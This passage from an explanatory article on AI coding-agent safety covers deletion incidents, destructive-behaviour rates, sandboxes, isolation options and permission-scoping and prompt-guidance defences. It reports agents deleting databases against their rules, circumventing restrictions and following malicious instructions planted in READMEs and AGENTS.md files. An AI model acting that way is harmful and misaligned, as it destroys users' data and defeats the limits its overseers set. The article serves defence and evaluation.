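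The October cases came from tests and Anthropic's internal use, and some of the tests sent Claude to websites with very little direction, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent following specific setup steps would do something similar.

### From accidents to rates

The deletion reports show that these accidents can happen, and the best ones show how. That is enough to justify fixing the way cleanup scripts handle links, even if only one person in a million loses files this way. But like the reports of malicious code, they don't count the sessions that went well, so they can't show how common such accidents are. They also can't show which agent causes the most accidents. Claude is involved in most of these cases, which could mean that it is less careful, that more people use it, or that journalists are more interested in it.

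Developers' own tests provide rates. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, with each new model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives two comparisons with earlier models:

| Test | Earlier model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate in a test of destructive actions | 25.0% (Opus 4.5) | 0.8% |
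| Destructive behaviour in Claude Code, from a prefilled start | 40–48% (Opus 4.6) | 18–25% |

In a prefilled start, the testers write the beginning of the model's response and let it continue. This can put the model in a situation it might have avoided, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting accidents. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 30 in one test, but destructive behaviour only roughly halved in the other. The second test also suggests that Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, was fairly likely to continue acting destructively once it had started.

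According to the same summary, Anthropic's monitoring found that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a long installation might need 200 of them. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each response carried the same independent risk, about 2% of such sessions would include at least one circumvention. The true figure could be much lower, and circumventing a restriction doesn't always cause damage. But monitoring for circumvention could miss an accident like the one with the junctions, where the agent was trying to do what the user had asked.

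Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode came closest to measuring how often accidents happen in everyday use, but it covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged.

### Backups or safer defaults

Many people blame the users. The developer who lost 48,218 files received more than 1,400 replies on Reddit in five days, and commenters generally agreed that he had neglected basic precautions, particularly a remote backup. Readers of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* said much the same about PocketOS, with one writing, "You are responsible for your system."

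They have a point, since a separate backup also helps when a disk fails or a laptop is stolen. Guillemot recovered a lot because copies of his files existed elsewhere. But backups only limit a loss after it has happened, and they can't undo a message to the police or a token sent to the wrong place. Users may also think they have a backup when they don't. Crane believed Railway was keeping backups he could use. The developer with the mirror had a Git repository, but the agent could delete the repository along with the files it was meant to protect.

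Another reader of Tom's Hardware blamed Railway for letting a single request delete a database and its backups without confirmation. Crane agrees and wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. He also wants access tokens with narrower permissions and backups kept separate from the database. He argues that instructions to the model aren't enough, because his agent broke its rules against destructive actions.

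Railway's response is the best argument for safer defaults. Its website already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but a request sent directly to its servers took effect immediately. Railway has now added the same 48-hour delay to those requests. The change protects customers who don't understand their tokens or have never checked their backups, and it barely inconveniences the others. It also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular deletion is dangerous, which the agents and their reviewers got wrong.

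Coding agents could do something similar on a personal computer. Commands such as `rm` normally bypass the recycle bin, so the harness could move files to a holding folder and empty it a day later. This wouldn't have suited Guillemot, who wanted to free disk space, because the files would have stayed on the disk for another day. The harness would also miss some deletions made inside scripts unless the operating system helped. But protection against losing a home folder is worth a day's delay, and people who need the space immediately could turn the holding folder off.

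Someone who has lost files should first stop the agent, since Abdelwahab warns that an agent may make its mistake worse by trying to fix it. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C* also advises against saving or installing anything on the affected disk, because new data can overwrite the lost files. Recovery tools often work on traditional hard disks but much less often on the solid-state drives in most modern laptops, because these drives may clear data soon after it is deleted. The version history of a cloud storage service is often a better place to look.

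## Isolating the agent from the rest of the machine

Isolation can stop a script from reaching the wrong files, whereas a backup only helps after the script has deleted them. Suppose Ana had run her test on a Mac, in a sandbox that allowed writing only in the test folder. According to Anthropic, the sandbox built into macOS checks where a path actually leads, so the operating system would have blocked the deletion of her photographs even though they passed the script's own check.

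### Limits outside the model

Unlike permission prompts and auto mode, isolation doesn't require anyone to recognise a dangerous action. OpenAI tells users on its *Sandbox* page, "You aren't just trusting the agent's intentions". The operating system only checks each action against fixed limits, so the result is the same whether the model misread a path or followed a hostile README.

Anthropic points out that the limits also apply to any script or program a command starts. A package's install script therefore runs under the same limits as `npm install`, even if nobody has read it.

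However, a sandbox doesn't restrict everything an agent can do. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's own file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. In Codex, browser tools and MCP servers have controls separate from the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Permissions* page. A sandboxed agent with a Cloudflare login could still change a website's address records, because that change happens on Cloudflare's computers.

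The sandbox's protection can also end with the session. OpenAI warns that other programs may later run files the agent wrote inside the sandbox, such as build steps and shell startup files. If a sandboxed agent installs Photo Sorter and the user then starts it from an ordinary terminal, the program runs with all the user's privileges.

### The built-in sandboxes

These are the defaults for agents on a user's own computer, from OpenAI's documentation of May 2026, Anthropic's of October 2026 and Cursor's pages from 2026:

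| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No | Yes, for commands that can run in it |
| Can write to | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace and temporary folders |
| Can read | Almost the whole disk | Almost the whole disk | The workspace, and other files depending on a setting |
| Network | Off | Needs approval for each new site | Open to a list of common sites, including npm and GitHub |
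| On macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| On Linux | bubblewrap and seccomp | bubblewrap | Landlock and seccomp |
| On Windows | Its own sandbox, or WSL2 | WSL2 only | WSL2 only |

On macOS, Seatbelt applies a list of rules to a program and everything it starts. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a program its own restricted view of the files and network, Landlock limits which files it can use, and seccomp blocks certain requests to the operating system. WSL2 runs Linux inside Windows. Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows, where one developer lost 48,218 files.

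OpenAI had to build its own sandbox for Windows. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the first version gave programs network settings that didn't work. This kept many ordinary tools offline, but a program could ignore the settings and connect anyway. The current version runs offline commands under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks that account's connections.

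These defaults are weakest at limiting what the agent can read. Windows normally stops one account from reading another's profile folder, but Codex's setup lets its sandbox accounts read the user's profile because the agent is meant to have the same read access as the user. As on other systems, the agent can then read SSH keys, and only the block on network access stops it from sending them out.

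Users can restrict reading further. Claude Code's `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting stops sandboxed commands from reading most personal files. Codex's permission profiles, which are still in beta, can block access to chosen files. Cursor can limit reading to the workspace.

It's also worth checking that the sandbox is on. Anthropic says that if a required package is missing on Linux, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen limits. A simple test is to ask the agent to use a shell command to create a file in the home folder. If the sandbox is on, the command should fail.

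A stranger's project may also include sandbox settings. Claude Code normally accepts a project's list of commands to run outside the sandbox, although these commands still go through the usual permission checks. In Cursor, the project's `sandbox.json` takes priority over the user's own file. Users should check these settings before the first session, just as they should check Cursor's `permissions.json`. Sandboxes also have bugs, so users should keep them up to date.

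### Stronger separation

Anthropic says that Claude Code's shell sandbox isn't enough on its own for fully unattended runs. Running the whole agent, including its file tools and MCP servers, inside a single isolation boundary gives stronger protection.

| Where the agent runs | What separates it from the user's files | What a bad installation could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| A second user account | File permissions | That account's files and logins, shared folders, the internet and the home network |
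| A container | A separate set of files and programs, usually with the computer's own kernel | Folders and logins that the user connects to it, and sites its network rules allow |
| A virtual machine | A separate operating system with its own kernel | Shared folders, anything copied in, and whatever its network settings allow |
| A spare computer | Separate hardware | Everything on that computer, accounts signed in there and the home network |
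| A cloud workspace | The provider's computers | The uploaded project, connected accounts and allowed sites |

A second account is free and easy to set up, but it should not have administrator rights. The user also has to avoid signing in to their usual email and cloud storage there, since this would give the agent access to much of what the separate account was meant to protect.

How well a container protects the machine depends on what the user makes available inside it. If that includes their whole home folder, it protects very little. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the Codex login. OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted projects, so it is a poor choice for testing a stranger's software.

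A virtual machine gives stronger protection because the program runs on a different kernel. Docker Sandboxes, a free product from the container software company Docker, runs agents in small virtual machines. According to Docker's *Policies* page, the product blocks web traffic unless a rule allows it, and its "Balanced" rules allow package managers and code-hosting sites. The agent's login can stay on the user's computer, as Docker explains for Cursor, and the user's Cursor settings aren't copied into the sandbox. Docker starts Cursor in the sandbox with approvals off, so safety depends on the virtual machine's isolation and on the user choosing carefully which folder to share.

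A spare computer offers similar protection without virtual-machine software, as long as it holds nothing important. A guest Wi-Fi network can keep it from reaching other devices at home. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the installation off the laptop. They also keep the user's GitHub token outside the machine where the agent works, though the agent still gets limited access to the project.

### One installation in three places

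Suppose a user pastes the Photo Sorter file into an agent, and one of the project's packages contains malicious code. In the first case, the agent runs on the user's ordinary account with no sandbox. In the second, it runs under Codex's default limits and the user refuses every exception. In the third, it runs in a virtual machine that has internet access and copies of 20 photographs, but no shared folders or personal logins.

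| | Ordinary account | Sandbox without a network | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the project from GitHub | Works | Fails | Works |
| Run `npm install` | Works | Fails | Works |
| Build and start the app | Works | Fails, with nothing to build | Works |
| Open `localhost:3000` | Works | Fails | Works in the virtual machine's browser |
| What the package could steal | Photographs, SSH keys and saved logins | Nothing, because it never arrives | The 20 copies |
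| What the package could delete | Nearly all the user's files | Nothing | Files in the virtual machine |

Even in the offline sandbox, a mistake by the agent could delete files in the workspace. The agent also couldn't download the software it was asked to install, so most users would probably let it connect to GitHub and npm. It could then download and run the malicious package. The package couldn't delete the original photographs, but it could read them and the SSH keys, and it would have a network connection. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as `github.com` can let data leave the sandbox.

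It is safer to download the project first, then start the agent in that folder, with network access limited to npm's registry and no access to files outside the folder. The agent then doesn't need to connect to GitHub unless one of the packages comes from there.

In the last step, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux keeps `localhost` private to each command, so the user's browser can't open the page. On macOS, the user first has to allow sandboxed commands to accept local connections, which also lets those commands connect to other programs listening on the computer. An agent that can't meet its DONE WHEN condition may ask to start the server outside the sandbox. If the user agrees, the malicious package gets the access it lacked during installation.

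The virtual machine avoids this problem because the browser and server both run inside it. If something goes wrong, the user can delete the machine or return to a saved copy from before the installation. Malicious code may stay inactive until it finds something worth stealing, so a successful trial doesn't prove that the program is harmless. Moving the program to the laptop later exposes the laptop to the same package.

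### Why users loosen the limits

In its article on auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer "breaks isolation". Installation nearly always needs the network and often writes files outside the project. For example, a global skill goes into the home folder, and package managers may keep downloaded files there.

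Cursor's experience sounds more positive. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox in February 2026. They don't explain how they compared the two groups, which may have done different work. Both accounts can be right, because a sandbox saves many approval prompts when an agent edits code and runs tests in one folder, but installing new software repeatedly requires access outside that folder.

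Some common tools, including Docker, don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. On macOS, GitHub's command-line tool may also fail when it tries to make a secure connection. Claude can then ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. The usual reviewer for the current mode decides whether to allow this, but bypass mode has no reviewer, so the command runs without review. An existing rule that allows the command also approves running it outside the sandbox, so a user who wrote a rule for `npm` to avoid interruptions may have let it run unsandboxed without realising.

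Users can turn off these second attempts by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`. More installations will then fail, but the user can decide each time whether the program is worth the extra access. Cursor offers more gradual control over network access, letting users allow only the sites they list, add the company's default sites, or open the whole network.

Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* argues that sandboxes around an agent are the wrong long-term design because agents constantly need the host computer for basic tasks such as installing packages. Docker sells an alternative, but its argument applies to the Photo Sorter example. Betts and colleagues rejected virtual machines on macOS for starting slowly and using too much memory. Wiesen rejected Microsoft's disposable Windows Sandbox because Codex needs the user's real project and tools, and because Home editions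 of Windows don't include the sandbox.

These are good objections for a programmer who uses an agent all day. They matter much less when someone just wants to try a single program from a stranger, because there is no existing project to connect and waiting a minute for a virtual machine to start is acceptable.

### Fixing permissions before the agent reads the project

A narrower approach gives the agent only the permissions its task needs. CapScope, a harness extension built by Bouras and colleagues, does this. Before the agent reads any of the project's contents, a separate model call uses the user's request and a list of file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code then turns the prediction into a fixed set of permissions that the model can't edit.

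Each permission is a pair $(e, \varphi)$. Here $e$ is a kind of effect (reading, writing or executing), and $\varphi$ is a test of the tool's arguments, such as whether a path lies inside `src/`. A permission covers the tool call $(t, \mathbf{a})$ if

$$\mathit{eff}(t) = e \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(\mathbf{a}) = \text{true},$$

where $\mathit{eff}(t)$ is the effect of tool $t$. The harness refuses any call that no permission covers. When an agent gives part of the job to a subagent, the subagent gets only the permissions it needs for that part, and these can't exceed the limits set at the start. A subagent that runs tests may therefore read the doctored notice about a signing key, but it has no permission to replace the key.

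Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs. They put a malicious instruction in a README, an AGENTS.md, a skill, a code comment or the output of a test. Each combination ran three times under each of four sets of permissions, for 300 runs, all with the inexpensive model Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Permissions | Attacks that worked | Repairs that worked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
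| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by every agent | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped because the attacks used ordinary actions, such as editing a project file, instead of obviously dangerous commands. CapScope stopped most of them even though the model followed the hostile text and attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md.

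CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the agent without restrictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The slowdown was clearer. The mean time more than doubled, partly because the model often kept trying an action after the harness blocked it. Two repairs also failed because the initial prediction left out permission to edit the necessary source files.

This is strong evidence that narrow permissions can stop attacks during small repairs, but the commands an installation needs are harder to predict. In the HerAgent tests, most successful setups needed commands that weren't in the original plan, so CapScope would either block many of them or have to ask the user. CapScope also doesn't control what a permitted command does. If the agent can run `npm install`, a sandbox still has to limit what the packages' own code can do.

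Pasted instructions are a more basic problem because CapScope derives its permissions from the user's request. If the user pastes in a stranger's setup text that includes a global installation, CapScope may permit it. CapScope would work better if the user described the task in their own words and saved the setup text in a file for the agent to read afterwards.

### Adding security guidance to the prompt

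Some defences only add text that warns the model about harmful actions. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model to write such guidance from examples of known attacks. The harness puts this guidance, a security skill of at most 10,000 characters, in the system prompt before the session starts. It adds at most 2,400 tokens to each model call but needs no second model while the agent works.

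They tested six models on RedCode, a collection of harmful coding tasks. Half of the tasks served as examples for writing the skills, and the other half were used to test them. Without a skill, the agents carried out 67.4% of the harmful actions on average. With one general skill, the figure fell to 43.6%. A skill written for the exact type of attack reduced it to 14.5%, but someone installing unfamiliar software can't know the type in advance, so 43.6% is the more relevant figure. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests, did about as well as the general skill, at 42.7%.

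Wu and colleagues also gave the models descriptions of 731 ordinary programming tasks. With the general skill, the models refused about 0.1% of them on safety grounds. The researchers didn't check whether the models could still complete the tasks, so this low rate of false alarms doesn't show that the skill left useful work unaffected.

Wu and colleagues wrote another general skill from recorded failures. With it, the model GPT-oss-120B carried out only 7.4% of the harmful actions, but it refused almost none of the requests. Most of its attempts failed. If the added text made the model worse at running commands in general, the model would also fail at ordinary work, and counting refusals wouldn't reveal this.

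The harmful tasks came in the request itself, so the test is somewhat relevant to malicious pasted text. It didn't separately measure instructions hidden in files, and the tasks weren't software installations. Agents with the general skill still carried out more than two in five harmful actions. Security guidance is an easy addition to a sandbox but a poor substitute for one, because the model can ignore it.

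### Credentials and backups

Users can also limit what an attacker can do with a stolen credential. A token for an installation should expire soon afterwards. It should also cover only the account and task the installation needs, unlike the token in the PocketOS case.

Claude Code can hide credentials from sandboxed commands, but it has no built-in list of secret files, so the user has to name each one. It can also give a command a placeholder and insert the real token only when the command contacts an approved site. A malicious package then can't copy the token but may be able to use it during the session, so limiting the token's permissions still matters.

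Codex's cloud service makes secrets available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work. This protects the secrets if the agent later reads hostile instructions. It protects them less against a malicious package, because the service also installs packages during setup, when it has network access. The safest choice for an unfamiliar project is to provide no secrets until a step fails without one.

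OpenAI recommends working on a separate Git branch and committing often, so that the user can undo changes to the project's files in small steps. Codex's sandbox makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, which protects the saved history from a faulty cleanup script. Claude Code and Cursor protect Git's settings and hooks, but neither lists the whole history as protected, so a copy of the history on another computer is useful, provided the agent has no login that lets it delete that copy.

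Git normally won't help recover photographs and documents outside the project. The user can copy these to an external drive and unplug it before starting the agent. An unsandboxed program can reach a connected drive like any other folder, and a synchronised cloud folder may copy a deletion to every device. The user can quickly check the backup by opening a few of its files on another computer.
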